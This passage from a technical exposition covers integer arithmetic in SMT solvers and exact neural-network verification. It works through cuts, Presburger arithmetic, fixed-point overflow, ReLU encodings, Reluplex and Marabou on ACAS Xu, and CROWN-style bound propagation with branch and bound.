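Simplex returns x = y = 1/2. The tableau row for x expresses it as half the sum of x + y and x − y, so x is at least 1/2. Since x is an integer, this gives the cut x ≥ 1. At x = 1, the last constraint requires y ≥ 2 and the middle one requires y ≤ 1. Larger values of x widen this gap, so the problem has no integer solution.

Cuts also change what counts as an infeasibility proof. The constraints 1 ≤ 3p − 3q ≤ 2 have no integer solutions, but no list of Farkas multipliers can prove this, because they have real solutions. A proof over the integers needs rounding steps as well as sums of constraints. *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (2026) notes that cuts give a complete proof system without branching, although many solvers combine cuts with branching for speed. Gomory's cuts can become complicated, so King recommends using them selectively.

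### The order in which solvers try these methods

Solvers generally run fast methods first. *A Practical Approach to SMT(LA(Z))* describes a solver that starts with simplex over the reals. If simplex finds no conflict, the solver passes the equations to a separate procedure, and it branches only after that. If its internal branching takes too long, it gives the split to the SAT engine as a new clause, so that the engine can learn from the conflicts on either side.

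*Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents a deliberately small solver for checking programs. After simplex, it applies the divisibility test, then a test that can quickly establish that an integer solution exists, then branch and bound. It has no Gomory cuts and may time out on unbounded problems. On programs written in Verus, a verification tool for Rust, it solved 87.4% of queries with its own arithmetic module and 85.8% with the more elaborate one from the solver Z3. This suggests that ordinary program checks rarely depend on elaborate integer methods. It does not show that simple methods are better, because Shah and colleagues attribute the loss to the work of keeping the two components synchronised.

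A solver can also branch on a sum instead of a single variable. In the example, the split "p − q ≤ 0 or p − q ≥ 1" rules out both cases immediately, since the first makes 3p − 3q at most 0 and the second makes it at least 3. CVC4 used a method called Cuts from Proofs to find such splits.

*A Simplex-Based Extension of Fourier-Motzkin for Solving Linear Integer Arithmetic* (Bobot, Conchon and colleagues, 2012) turned a related idea into a procedure that always terminates. The procedure uses simplex to look for an expression that the constraints confine to a finite range, even if the variables have no limits. In 1 ≤ 3p − 3q ≤ 2, that expression is 3p − 3q, which can only be 1 or 2. Neither is divisible by 3, so the constraints have no integer solution. Bobot and colleagues prove that a set of inequalities that confines no expression in this way has infinitely many integer solutions. King's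 inequality in x, y and z is an example.

*A Reduction from Unbounded Linear Mixed Arithmetic Problems into Bounded Problems* (2018) reported that no leading SMT solver was known to guarantee termination for integer or mixed arithmetic, and proposed a transformation that would provide this guarantee. Shah and colleagues leave that transformation to future work. For a controller, the practical remedy is to state the range of every code and counter, which the hardware already fixes.

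### Presburger arithmetic

The questions so far have been about whether some values exist. An engineer might also ask whether every sensor code has a command that keeps the plant within its bound, which combines "for all" with "there exists". The theory of whole numbers with addition, order and these quantifiers is called Presburger arithmetic, after Mojżesz Presburger, who showed in 1929 that an algorithm can decide whether any statement in it is true. No such algorithm exists once variables can be multiplied together, even for polynomial constraints over the integers without quantifiers.

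Cooper's method decides Presburger formulas by eliminating quantifiers. It replaces "there exists p" with a finite list of candidates that depend on the other variables. For example, "there exists p with 1 ≤ 3p − 3q ≤ 2" is true if 3p, a multiple of three, can lie in the range from 3q + 1 to 3q + 2. Divisibility by three repeats every three numbers, so the method only needs to try 3q + 1, 3q + 2 and 3q + 3 as values of 3p. The first two are not multiples of three and the last is too large, so the formula is false for every q.

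William Pugh's Omega test instead extends Fourier-Motzkin elimination. Eliminating p from the example in the ordinary way leaves 3q + 1 ≤ 3q + 2, which is true, so the contradiction goes undetected. The Omega test also checks whether a whole number fits between the two limits, which Monniaux notes may require enumerating cases. Bobot and colleagues report that on larger problems the number of inequalities grows until they fill the computer's memory.

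Deciding Presburger formulas takes at least doubly exponential time in the worst case. Without quantifiers, the problem is NP-complete. It is in NP because Papadimitriou's limit, though enormous, has few enough digits that a program can check a proposed solution within it in polynomial time. The problem is NP-hard even without any "or", unlike over the reals, because an integer variable between 0 and 1 acts as a true-or-false symbol, and "a or b or c" becomes a + b + c ≥ 1.

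### A fixed-point multiplication

Suppose an engineer changes the clamped controller so that it multiplies the deviation by a gain of 1.2 before clamping, and the processor stores numbers with eight fractional bits. Each stored number then counts units of 1/256. The gain would be 307.2 units, so the processor stores 307, which represents 307/256, or about 1.1992. To apply the gain, the code multiplies the stored deviation x by 307 and shifts the result right by eight bits, which divides by 256 and rounds down. The result y satisfies:

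256y + r = 307x, with 0 ≤ r ≤ 255

The remainder r is the amount that rounding discards. The equation is linear because 307 is a constant, and it describes the rounding exactly as long as x, y and r are integers.

For deviations between −2 and 2, x lies between −512 and 512. The engineer claims that over this range y falls at most 1.3 units, or about 0.005, below the intended value 1.2x. The negated claim is 1.2x − y > 1.3, which is the same as 12x − 10y > 13.

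Over the reals, this is satisfiable. With x = 512 and r = 255, y is about 613.004 and the gap is about 1.396 units. But y cannot be 613.004. Since 12x − 10y is even, it must be at least 14, so 6x − 5y ≥ 7. Multiplying by 256 and replacing 256y with 307x − r gives:

x + 5r ≥ 1,792

The left side is at most 512 + 5 · 255 = 1,787, so the negated claim is unsatisfiable. A single rounding step was enough to eliminate the false alarm and prove the claim. The largest gap that actually occurs is 1.2 units, for instance at x = 511.

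An engineer could avoid integers by keeping the real-number formula and adding an error of up to 0.005 to the command. This relaxation is sound, but it can make the proof fail. At a deviation of 2, the clamped loop has no margin, so a command that is 0.005 too small would let the next deviation reach 2.0025. The actual code makes no such error there, because it computes 614 units, clamps them to 256 and outputs exactly 1.

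The encoding must also round the same way the code does. In C, dividing −307 by 256 rounds towards zero and gives −1, while the right shift on a typical processor gives −2. The constraint 0 ≤ r ≤ 255 is correct only for the shift.

### Overflow and bit-vectors

The integer formula places no limit on 307x, but a signed 16-bit register holds only values from −32,768 to 32,767. At x = 107, a deviation of about 0.42, the product is 32,849. If the code stores it in such a register, the value wraps around to −32,687, and the shift gives −128. The controller then commands −0.5 instead of 0.5 and steers the vehicle away from the lane centre. A solver using the formula above would miss this overflow and still conclude that the product is accurate to 1.3 units.

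The engineer can repair the integer formula by proving separately that 307x always fits in the register. In this example the proof would fail and reveal the fault. Alternatively, the formula can describe the wrap-around and remain linear by setting the register's value to 307x − 65,536k, where k is whatever whole number brings the result into range.

Bit-vector solvers account for overflow automatically because they represent every number as a fixed-length string of bits. They usually translate each operation into a logic circuit, which a SAT engine then analyses. Shifts, bit masks and products of two variables all have exact circuits, and the search always terminates in principle because there are finitely many bit patterns. However, the translation obscures the arithmetic structure of the problem. Linear arithmetic exposes the contradiction between 1,792 and 1,787 with one addition of inequalities,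 but a SAT engine has to derive it from the individual carries of adders. Bit-vectors therefore suit code that manipulates bits. For code that mostly adds and scales, integer reasoning is a better fit, provided that the engineer accounts for overflow.

### Quantised neural networks

A quantised ReLU network repeats the fixed-point multiplication in every node. Each rounding adds a remainder like r, and each ReLU adds an "or", which an integer program represents with a variable restricted to 0 and 1. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) cites QVIP, a 2023 tool that translates fixed-point networks into integer linear constraints to verify them exactly.

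Another option is to check the network as a program. *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (2025) applies ESBMC, an SMT-based program checker, to quantised graph networks, which take a graph as input instead of a fixed list of numbers. ReLU and other piecewise-linear activations have exact encodings. Batch normalisation, a rescaling step that contains a square root, must first be rewritten as multiplication and addition with constants.

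*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) proves that verifying a quantised network at a fixed precision is NP-complete, as it is for networks with exact rational arithmetic. Quantisation therefore does not make verification easier in the worst case, even though it leaves finitely many inputs. The result holds whether the property consists of linear constraints or of bit-vector formulas.

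Quantisation does not by itself make the verification problem harder, although many readers took a 2021 result to show that it does. Henzinger and colleagues proved that a quantised version is PSPACE-hard, which puts it among problems that researchers believe to be harder than NP. Alsmann and colleagues attribute the increase in difficulty to the bit-vector language in which that version states its properties. They also show that the difficulty depends on how the problem specifies the number of bits. Writing "64" takes two digits, but a network input of that width takes 64 bits, so the input can be exponentially longer than the description of its width.

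These theorems describe worst cases and give no running times, so they can't be used to predict whether a particular controller will take longer to verify after quantisation. Verification time depends heavily on the size of the controller's input. A controller that reads one 12-bit sensor and keeps no memory has 4,096 possible inputs, and a program can run it on all of them. Two such sensors give about 17 million combinations, which is still manageable. Five 16-bit readings give 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴, which is too many to test, so a solver has to analyse the network instead.

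## Encoding a ReLU network exactly in linear arithmetic

To analyse a network, a solver needs it in the form of constraints, and most of a ReLU network is already linear. Call a node's weighted sum, including the added constant, z and its output a. The equation for z belongs to linear real arithmetic. The step from z to a = ReLU(z) is not linear, because the function has a corner at zero, but it is linear on each side of the corner. A two-way choice therefore describes it exactly:

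(z ≥ 0 and a = z) or (z ≤ 0 and a = 0)

A ReLU is active in the first case and inactive in the second. At z = 0, both cases apply and give the same output. A network with n ReLUs becomes a set of linear equations with n choices between active and inactive, and each input fixes the values of all the other variables. The clamp has two ReLUs, so there are four combinations of choices. One is impossible because it requires both x ≤ −1 and x ≥ 1, and the other three are the branches of the controller.

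In SMT-LIB, the standard input language of SMT solvers, an engineer can also write the choice as an if-then-else expression that sets a to z if z ≥ 0 and to 0 otherwise. Katz and colleagues used this form when they tested general solvers on networks.

The property must also be linear, even when the controller picks an option from a list. An ACAS Xu network scores five advisories and advises the one with the lowest score. To negate "the network never advises clear of conflict", an engineer writes four linear constraints, each stating that the score for clear of conflict is no higher than that of one other advisory. Negating "the network always advises a strong right turn" requires an "or", because any of the other four advisories could have the lowest score.

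Engineers state properties in units such as feet and radians, but networks usually read rescaled numbers. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024), which describes a network verifier, calls this mismatch the embedding gap. Rescaling by constants is linear, so the formula can include it. If the engineer leaves it out, the solver checks the wrong inputs and may prove a bound for situations the property wasn't meant to cover.

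### The same choice with a binary variable

Optimisation programs such as Gurobi work with linear constraints and integer variables. To use one, an engineer replaces each "or" with a variable d that is 0 or 1. If z always lies between −L and U, for positive constants L and U, these constraints describe the ReLU:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ Ud, a ≤ z + L(1 − d)

When d = 1, the second and fourth constraints force a = z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0. When d = 0, the first and third force a = 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. This is called the big-M encoding, after the letter textbooks use for the large constants.

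The encoding is exact only if L and U are valid bounds on z. In the clamp, the second ReLU has z = x − 1, which lies between −3 and 1 when |x| ≤ 2, so L = 3 and U = 1 are correct. If the engineer enters L = 1 instead, the last constraint for an inactive ReLU becomes 0 ≤ x − 1 + 1, so x cannot be negative. The formula then excludes the negative half of the deviations, and the solver can return "unsatisfiable", wrongly indicating that the controller satisfies a bound it breaks in that half. Deleting the negated bound and solving again would not expose the mistake, because the remaining deviations still satisfy the formula.

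Constants that are too large are safe but make the solver slower. The solver begins with a relaxation in which d can take any value between 0 and 1. At x = 0, the second ReLU of the clamp outputs 0, but the relaxation allows outputs up to 0.5 with the correct constants and up to 499.5 with L = U = 1,000. The solver can prove almost nothing from a relaxation this loose, so it has to branch on more of the ReLUs.

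Sälzer and Lange (2022) point out in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* that suitable constants are guaranteed to exist for every node only if the property bounds every input. A controller's sensor ranges usually provide these bounds. The version with "or" needs no constants.

### Why the worst case is exponential

Each of n ReLUs can be active or inactive, so simplex may have to check as many as 2ⁿ conjunctions of linear constraints. Katz and colleagues reported that general solvers come close to this worst case in practice, and that the direct encoding therefore works only for very small networks.

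To prove that the problem is NP-complete, they translated 3-SAT, a standard hard problem, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of three true-or-false variables, or their negations, to be true. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The network computes the negation of x as 1 − x, and a clause as

1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃)

This equals 0 if all three inputs are 0, and 1 if at least one is 1. The network adds up the results for all m clauses, and the verifier checks whether the sum can equal m. A fast verifier for all ReLU networks would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

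The inputs of a network are real numbers, however, so the proof also has to rule out values between 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues added the expression ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) for each input, with a small ε, and required it to lie between 0 and ε. They intended this to keep x within ε of 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange showed that every x from 0 to 1 passes the test. The error breaks the translation. If every input is 1/2, every negated input is 1/2 as well, and each clause gives 1 − ReLU(1 − 1.5) = 1. The network then reaches the sum m for every formula, even a contradictory one. Sälzer and Lange's repair requires

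ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2 = 0

which is true only at x = 0 and x = 1.

They also filled a gap in the other half of the proof, which has to show that a program can check a proposed solution quickly. Katz and colleagues proposed to guess an input and run the network on it, but did not show that an input with reasonably few digits always exists. Sälzer and Lange instead guess the state of each ReLU and solve the remaining linear constraints, for which known results about linear programs guarantee a solution with reasonably few digits. Neither correction changes the theorem, and the conference version of their work, *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), found no reason to doubt it.

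The repaired proof also shows that the difficulty comes from the ReLUs. If the number of ReLUs is bounded by a constant, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, regardless of how many inputs and weights the network has. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes that without ReLUs, the network is a single linear function and each verification question is a linear program.

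Researchers have since looked for restrictions that would make ReLU networks easy to verify, mostly without success. Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem is NP-hard even with one hidden layer and one output. In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) proved that it is NP-complete for networks with many layers, even with only four nodes per layer and a single input between 0 and 1. With one node per layer it takes polynomial time, and the cases of two and three are open. According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), no method can do much better than simple enumeration in how its running time grows with the number of inputs.

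These results concern the hardest networks of each shape. In early experiments, Kuper and colleagues found that networks with many narrow layers were generally easier to verify than networks with a few wide ones. Engineers can use this as a rule of thumb when designing a controller, but the result on four-node layers means narrow layers do not guarantee an easy proof.

### Reluplex: repairing ReLUs before splitting on them

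Katz and colleagues designed their procedure, Reluplex, to postpone the choices and avoid as many of them as possible. Like simplex, it lets basic variables temporarily violate their bounds, and it also lets a ReLU's input and output temporarily violate the ReLU constraint.

Each ReLU gets two variables, z for its input and a for its output. The tableau contains the linear equations of the network and treats z and a as unrelated, except that a cannot be negative. A separate list records which variables form a pair. The solver then works as follows:

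1. If a variable is out of bounds, repair it with the usual simplex pivots and updates. If simplex finds a row that it cannot repair, the current case has no solution.
2. If every variable is within bounds but some pair violates a = ReLU(z), repair that pair. Either set a to ReLU(z), or set z to a. If the variable to change is basic, pivot it out first, because updates apply only to nonbasic variables.
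3. If the repair pushed another variable out of bounds, go back to step 1.
4. If the solver has already repaired the same pair five times, split on it. One case assumes z ≥ 0 and the other z ≤ 0.
5. If all bounds and all pairs hold, return "satisfiable". If every case has failed, return "unsatisfiable".

The limit of five came from experiments. The solver can split on each ReLU only once along any branch, so the procedure terminates with any fixed limit, provided that the simplex steps follow a rule that prevents cycles.

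"Unsatisfiable" is a valid answer even if the solver never split on some of the ReLUs. The tableau without the ReLU pair constraints is a relaxation of the network, so if it has no solution, the network has none either.

### An example with two ReLUs

Katz and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a network that has one input x, two ReLUs and one output y:

z₁ = x, z₂ = −x, y = a₁ + a₂

The query asks whether y can lie between 0.5 and 1 when x lies between 0 and 1. For such inputs the output equals the input, so the answer should be yes. (The paper describes input and output as always identical, but its equations give y = |x|, which differs for negative inputs.)

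The solver adds a helper variable for each equation, and each helper must stay at zero: e₁ = z₁ − x, e₂ = z₂ + x and e₃ = y − a₁ − a₂. The helpers start as the basic variables, and every variable starts at zero.

| Stage | x | z₁ | a₁ | z₂ | a₂ | y | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| After raising y and a₁ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a₁ is not ReLU(z₁) |
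| After raising z₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | z₁ is not x |
| After raising x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | z₂ is not −x |
| After lowering z₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | nothing |

The solver first raises y to 0.5. This makes e₃ equal to 0.5, so the solver pivots e₃ with a₁ and returns e₃ to zero, which raises a₁ to 0.5. All variables are now within their bounds, but the first ReLU has input 0 and output 0.5. The solver repairs the pair by raising z₁ to 0.5. This pushes e₁ out of bounds, and pivoting it with x raises x to 0.5. That pushes e₂ out of bounds, and pivoting it with z₂ lowers z₂ to −0.5. The second ReLU's output of 0 is correct for an input of −0.5, so the solver returns "satisfiable" with x = y = 0.5, without having split on either ReLU.

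A query with no solution usually needs some splits. For example, if x ranges from −1 to 1, y cannot reach 1.5 because y = |x|. But the linear equations alone allow it, for instance with a₁ = 1.5, so simplex finds no contradiction, and each repair of one ReLU violates another constraint. After five repairs, the solver splits on the first ReLU. If z₁ ≥ 0, then x ≥ 0 and z₂ = −x ≤ 0, so the second ReLU must be inactive. The output is then y = x, which is at most 1 and cannot reach 1.5. The case z₁ ≤ 0 fails in the same way with the roles reversed, so the solver examines two cases instead of four.

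The solver settled the second ReLU by bound tightening, the same calculation as the bound refinement described earlier. Solvers for ordinary linear arithmetic use bound tightening sparingly because it takes time. In Reluplex, each new bound can also settle a ReLU, which may halve the remaining work. On the ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues often saw that once the solver had split on about 10% of the ReLUs, bound tightening settled the rest.

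The solver can also use tightened bounds to decide how far to backtrack. If a variable's lower bound rises above its upper bound after eight nested splits, but the contradiction follows from the first five, the solver can undo the last three at once.

Katz and colleagues describe another shortcut that is safe only for finding violations. If the lower bound of z is only slightly below zero, the solver can require z ≥ 0 and treat the ReLU as active. Any solution it then finds also satisfies the original formula. But finding none does not prove the safety bound, because the original formula may still have a solution with z negative.

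### The 2017 tests on ACAS Xu

Each of the 45 prototype ACAS Xu networks handles one combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). Its five inputs are the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds. It has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. The developers used many small networks instead of a large one because of hardware limits, and Kuper and colleagues report that the small networks were also easier to verify.

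Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with five existing solvers on eight simple queries, with a time limit of four hours per query. For each query, the solver had to determine whether one output of a network could reach a given value. In all eight cases the output could.

| Solver | Queries solved | Time per solved query |
|---|---|---|
| CVC4 | 0 of 8 | – |
| Z3 | 0 of 8 | – |
| Yices | 2 of 8 | 1 and 37 seconds |
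| MathSAT | 2 of 8 | 34 and 163 minutes |
| Gurobi | 3 of 8 | 1 second each |
| Reluplex | 8 of 8 | 2 to 93 seconds |

The first four are general SMT solvers. Katz and colleagues attributed their poor results to the lack of direct support for ReLUs and the use of exact arithmetic. Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic, which is faster but makes its answers less certain, so the comparison does not show how much of the gap came from postponing the splits. Gurobi, which also uses floating-point arithmetic, solved a query within a second if it needed no splits and timed out otherwise. Its encoding used the same very large constant for every ReLU. As in the clamp example, this makes the relaxation loose and splits more likely. Because all eight queries were satisfiable, the test measured how well the solvers find violations, not how well they prove bounds.

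A second test did require proofs. It used ten properties, some of which applied to many networks and others to just one.

| Property | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: the score for clear of conflict stays below a threshold | Proved for 41 networks, 4 timeouts | 110 hours |
| 2. Same situation: clear of conflict is never the worst choice | Violated in 35 networks, proved for 1 | 23 hours |
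| 3. Intruder directly ahead and approaching: never clear of conflict | Proved for 42 networks | 8 hours |
| 4. Intruder directly ahead, moving away more slowly: never clear of conflict | Proved for 42 networks | 3.5 hours |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | Proved | 5 hours |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: clear of conflict | Proved | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | Timeout | – |
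| 8. Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left: clear of conflict or weak left | Violated | 11 hours |
| 9. Intruder near, previous advisory weak right: strong left | Proved | 28 hours |
| 10. Intruder far away: clear of conflict | Proved | 5.5 hours |

Of 171 combinations of network and property, Reluplex proved that the property held in 130, found violations in 36 and timed out on 5. The completed runs took about ten days in total. For the first property, the solver made roughly 37,000 splits per network, and the maximum nesting depth averaged 47. A full tree of that depth would have more than 10¹⁴ branches, so the solver discarded nearly all of them without exploring them.

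Katz and colleagues dealt with the two violated properties differently. They accepted the 35 violations of the second property because the networks are biased towards repeating an advisory. This is consistent with their choice to check the property only on networks where the previous advisory was something other than clear of conflict. For the eighth property, they blamed the network. The violating input revealed a disagreement with the original lookup table, which simulations had also shown, and they planned to retrain the network. The solver produced the same kind of output in both cases, and a person had to decide whether the property or the controller was at fault.

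The proved properties are also narrower than their one-line descriptions. The third property covers only intruders between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, almost exactly head-on, with both aircraft flying faster than 950 feet per second. At those speeds they would meet in under a second. The 42 proofs do not cover the same encounter ten seconds earlier, when a turn would help more.

Researchers still use these networks as a benchmark. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists all 45, with ten specifications and 186 instances. Current verifiers are far faster on them than Reluplex was.

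### From Reluplex to Marabou

The same research group and its collaborators rewrote Reluplex from scratch as Marabou. Its current architecture dates from version 2.0, which Wu and colleagues described in 2024. As in DPLL(T), one part still searches over the states of the ReLUs while another examines the linear constraints at each step. Marabou also accepts other activation functions, including several that are not piecewise linear.

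A newer procedure, DeepSoI, has replaced the Reluplex repairs as the default. It applies the idea behind King and Barrett's simplex method to ReLUs. DeepSoI adds up the ReLUs' errors and uses a partly random search to find values that bring the total to zero while satisfying a relaxation of the constraints. The total gives the solver a measure of progress that Reluplex lacked. If the solver has to split on a ReLU, it chooses the one with the greatest estimated effect on the total. Wu and colleagues report that DeepSoI consistently outperforms the older procedure.

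Marabou 2.0 also follows Dutertre and de Moura in letting choices change bounds but not equations, and it prepares each ReLU for this before the search begins. For example, it can introduce a variable s = a − z with s ≥ 0. It can then add the bound s ≤ 0 to assume that the ReLU is active, or a ≤ 0 to assume that it is inactive. Wu and colleagues measured a drop of more than 50% in the simplex component's running time.

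At every step, Marabou also uses the network's structure to calculate ranges for the nodes layer by layer, instead of treating the network as an unordered list of equations. It can also pass the whole problem to Gurobi as a mixed-integer program, first tightening the bounds to avoid the oversized constants of 2017. Wu and colleagues included this option because Gurobi and their own search tend to do well on different problems.

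On 745 problems from four applications, Marabou 2.0 was at least twice as fast as an early version on 428 and at least ten times as fast on 263. Median peak memory fell from 604 to 57 megabytes. Marabou 2.0 came second in the 2023 network verification competition and first among tools that didn't use GPUs. It can also produce infeasibility proofs based on Farkas' lemma, and did so for 113 of 180 ACAS Xu problems.

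Marabou 2.0 still lacked full clause learning, which general SMT solvers have used for decades. *PICID* (2025) provides a proof-driven form of it. The multipliers in an infeasibility proof show which ReLU assumptions a contradiction depends on, which is the information needed to learn a clause. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes Marabou as a CPU-based verifier that combines an SMT-based search with PICID, and tests further improvements on it and one other state-of-the-art tool.

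### What general SMT solvers can do with networks today

Any solver for linear real arithmetic can in principle verify any ReLU network, since the encoding uses nothing else. In practice, network size limits what these solvers can verify. According to Kuper and colleagues, SMT-based verification before Reluplex was limited to networks of fewer than ten neurons, and on the eight queries of 2017, general solvers mostly failed at 300 neurons. General solvers have improved since then, so these figures do not mark the limit today.

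The entries in the 2026 competition give some indirect evidence. None of the thirteen tools that Ladner and colleagues list is a general SMT solver, and Marabou is not on the list. One entrant, SobolBox, uses Z3, but only to read the input bounds from the specification and to compare estimated output ranges with the property. Because SobolBox estimates those ranges by sampling and optimisation, its "unsatisfiable" answers are not proofs.

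The methods of SMT solvers have remained more useful for verifying networks than the general solvers have. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, combines DPLL(T) and clause learning with a theory solver built for networks. The paper that introduced it, *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023), presents this specialised solver for linear real arithmetic as the part that lets clause learning speed up verification. The theory solver reasons about whole layers, while a general solver receives the same network as thousands of unrelated constraints.

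General solvers keep one advantage, which is that they accept a wider range of formulas. The competition's first specification format, VNN-LIB 1.0, was a small subset of SMT-LIB. It could not express linear constraints relating several variables, or properties involving more than one copy of a network. Version 2.0, introduced in 2026, adds both. General solvers have always accepted such formulas, and they also accept whole-number counters, operating modes and ordinary program code in the same formula as the network. They remain the more direct choice for a controller with a few ReLUs and a lot of other logic, like the clamp inside a larger program.

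## Linear bounds and case splitting in current network verifiers

A search over the ReLUs of a network can visit thousands of subproblems, each with its own assumptions about which ReLUs are active. Reluplex ran simplex on each one. If simplex stops halfway, it has neither a solution nor a proof. It also makes its pivots one after another, so it is poorly suited to graphics processors (GPUs), which are fast because they apply the same operation to many numbers at once.

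The leading verifiers have therefore replaced simplex with bound propagation, which works through the layers of a network and returns a range certain to contain the output. This range can be wider than the true one, but the calculation is mainly matrix multiplication, and a GPU can handle many subproblems in one batch. According to Ladner and colleagues, the best tools in 2025 and 2026 combined bound propagation on GPUs with case splits.

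### Intervals and triangles

The simplest version is interval propagation. It takes a range for every value in one layer and calculates the smallest and largest weighted sum each node in the next layer could receive. For the largest sum, it multiplies each positive weight by the upper end of the range and each negative weight by the lower end. It then applies the ReLU to both ends. For the clamp with x between −2 and 2, this gives the crude range for u from the first section, −2 to 2.

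Intervals alone can show that many ReLUs need no split, because their inputs cannot change sign. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, call the remaining ReLUs unstable. Both ReLUs of the clamp are unstable on this range.

The triangle relaxation describes an unstable ReLU more closely. If z lies between −L and U, the output a satisfies:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ U(z + L)/(L + U)

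On a graph of a against z, these three lines enclose a triangle whose two lower edges are the ReLU. The big-M encoding produces the same triangle when its variable d can take fractional values.

For the clamp, u = p − q − 1, where p and q are again the outputs of the two ReLUs. The input x + 1 of the first ReLU lies between −1 and 3, which gives p ≤ 0.75x + 1.5. The second ReLU gives q ≥ 0 and q ≥ x − 1. The command u is therefore at most 0.75x + 0.5 when x ≤ 1, and at most 1.5 − 0.25x when x ≥ 1. Both expressions peak at x = 1 with the value 1.25, where the relaxation allows p = 2.25 although the real value is 2. This bound is tighter than the interval bound of 2 because the calculation uses the fact that both ReLUs depend on the same x, but it still does not prove u ≤ 1.

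### Carrying linear bounds backwards

Finding the peak at 1.25 meant solving a linear program, which is easy with one input and two ReLUs but slow with thousands. CROWN, a method from 2018, avoids the linear program by keeping only one upper and one lower line for each ReLU. To find an upper bound on the output, it works backwards:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last layer's ReLU outputs.
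2. Replace each ReLU output with a line in its input z. Use the upper line if the weight is positive and the lower line if it is negative.
3. Replace each z with its weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, and repeat until only the network's inputs remain.
4. Find the largest value of this linear expression by setting each input to the upper end of its range if its coefficient is positive, and to the lower end if it is negative.

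To draw the lines, the verifier also needs the range of every hidden node, which it can find by running the same procedure on each node, one layer at a time.

The upper line is the top edge of the triangle. For the lower line there is a choice, because a ≥ αz is true for any slope α between 0 and 1. In the clamp, the backward calculation gives:

u ≤ (0.75x + 1.5) − α(x − 1) − 1 = (0.75 − α)x + 0.5 + α

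CROWN sets the slope α to 1 if U is larger than L and to 0 otherwise, which leaves the smaller area between the two lines. For the second ReLU of the clamp, L is 3 and U is 1, so α = 0. The bound is 0.75 · 2 + 0.5 = 2, which is no better than the interval bound. With α = 0.5, it would be 1.5. With α = 0.75, x cancels and the bound is 1.25, the same as the linear program's bound.

A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes by gradient descent, the same technique used to train a network's weights. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, apart from rounding error, so the verifier can stop after any number of steps and use the best bound found so far.

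The slopes are closely related to the multipliers in Farkas' lemma. The constraint q ≥ 0.75(x − 1) is the sum of 0.25 times q ≥ 0 and 0.75 times q ≥ x − 1. Adding p ≤ 0.75x + 1.5 gives p − q ≤ 2.25, which is u ≤ 1.25. Gradient steps thus adjust the same kind of multipliers that simplex finds by pivoting. Poorly chosen multipliers weaken the bound but do not make it false.

α,β-CROWN, the verifier built on these methods, also adjusts the slopes behind the hidden nodes' ranges together with those for the output. This can give it tighter bounds than a linear program that fixes those ranges in advance.

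### Splitting a ReLU

No slope can bring the clamp's bound below 1.25, because the relaxation allows that value. The verifier therefore has to use branch and bound, which splits the problem into two cases at an unstable ReLU and calculates new bounds for each. It discards any case where the new bounds prove the property and splits the others again.

Splitting on the first ReLU of the clamp is enough to prove the upper bound, even with the second ReLU still relaxed. If the first ReLU is active, p equals x + 1, so u = x − q. The lower line with slope 1, q ≥ x − 1, then gives u ≤ 1. If the first ReLU is inactive, p is zero and u = −q − 1, which is at most −1.

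A split on the second ReLU helps less. If this ReLU is inactive, q is zero and u ≤ 0.75x + 0.5. Over the whole range of x, that expression reaches 2, because the calculation has not used the assumption x ≤ 1. β-CROWN includes the assumption by giving it a multiplier β ≥ 0. Since x − 1 is never positive in this case, subtracting β(x − 1) can only raise the right-hand side:

u ≤ 0.75x + 0.5 − β(x − 1)

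With β = 0.75, x cancels again and the bound is 1.25. The active case also gives 1.25, with β = 0.25, so the split does not improve on the original relaxation. To tighten the bound, the verifier has to recalculate the input range of the first ReLU. If x ≤ 1, that input is at most 2 instead of 3, which lowers the top edge of the ReLU's triangle, and the bound becomes exactly 1. If x ≥ 1, the first ReLU is always active and u equals 1.

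Branch and bound makes the method complete, at least in exact arithmetic, because splitting on every ReLU leaves only linear constraints. By Farkas' lemma, every case without a violation then has multipliers that prove this. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN can also compute tight ranges for the hidden nodes and then pass the problem to a mixed-integer solver.

Controllers often have few inputs, so the verifier can split the input range instead. Splitting the clamp's range at x = 0 leaves one unstable ReLU in each half, and the linear bounds then prove both u ≤ 1 and u ≥ −1. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA List, can split the inputs of smaller networks this way. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, so the approach does not suit networks that read whole images.

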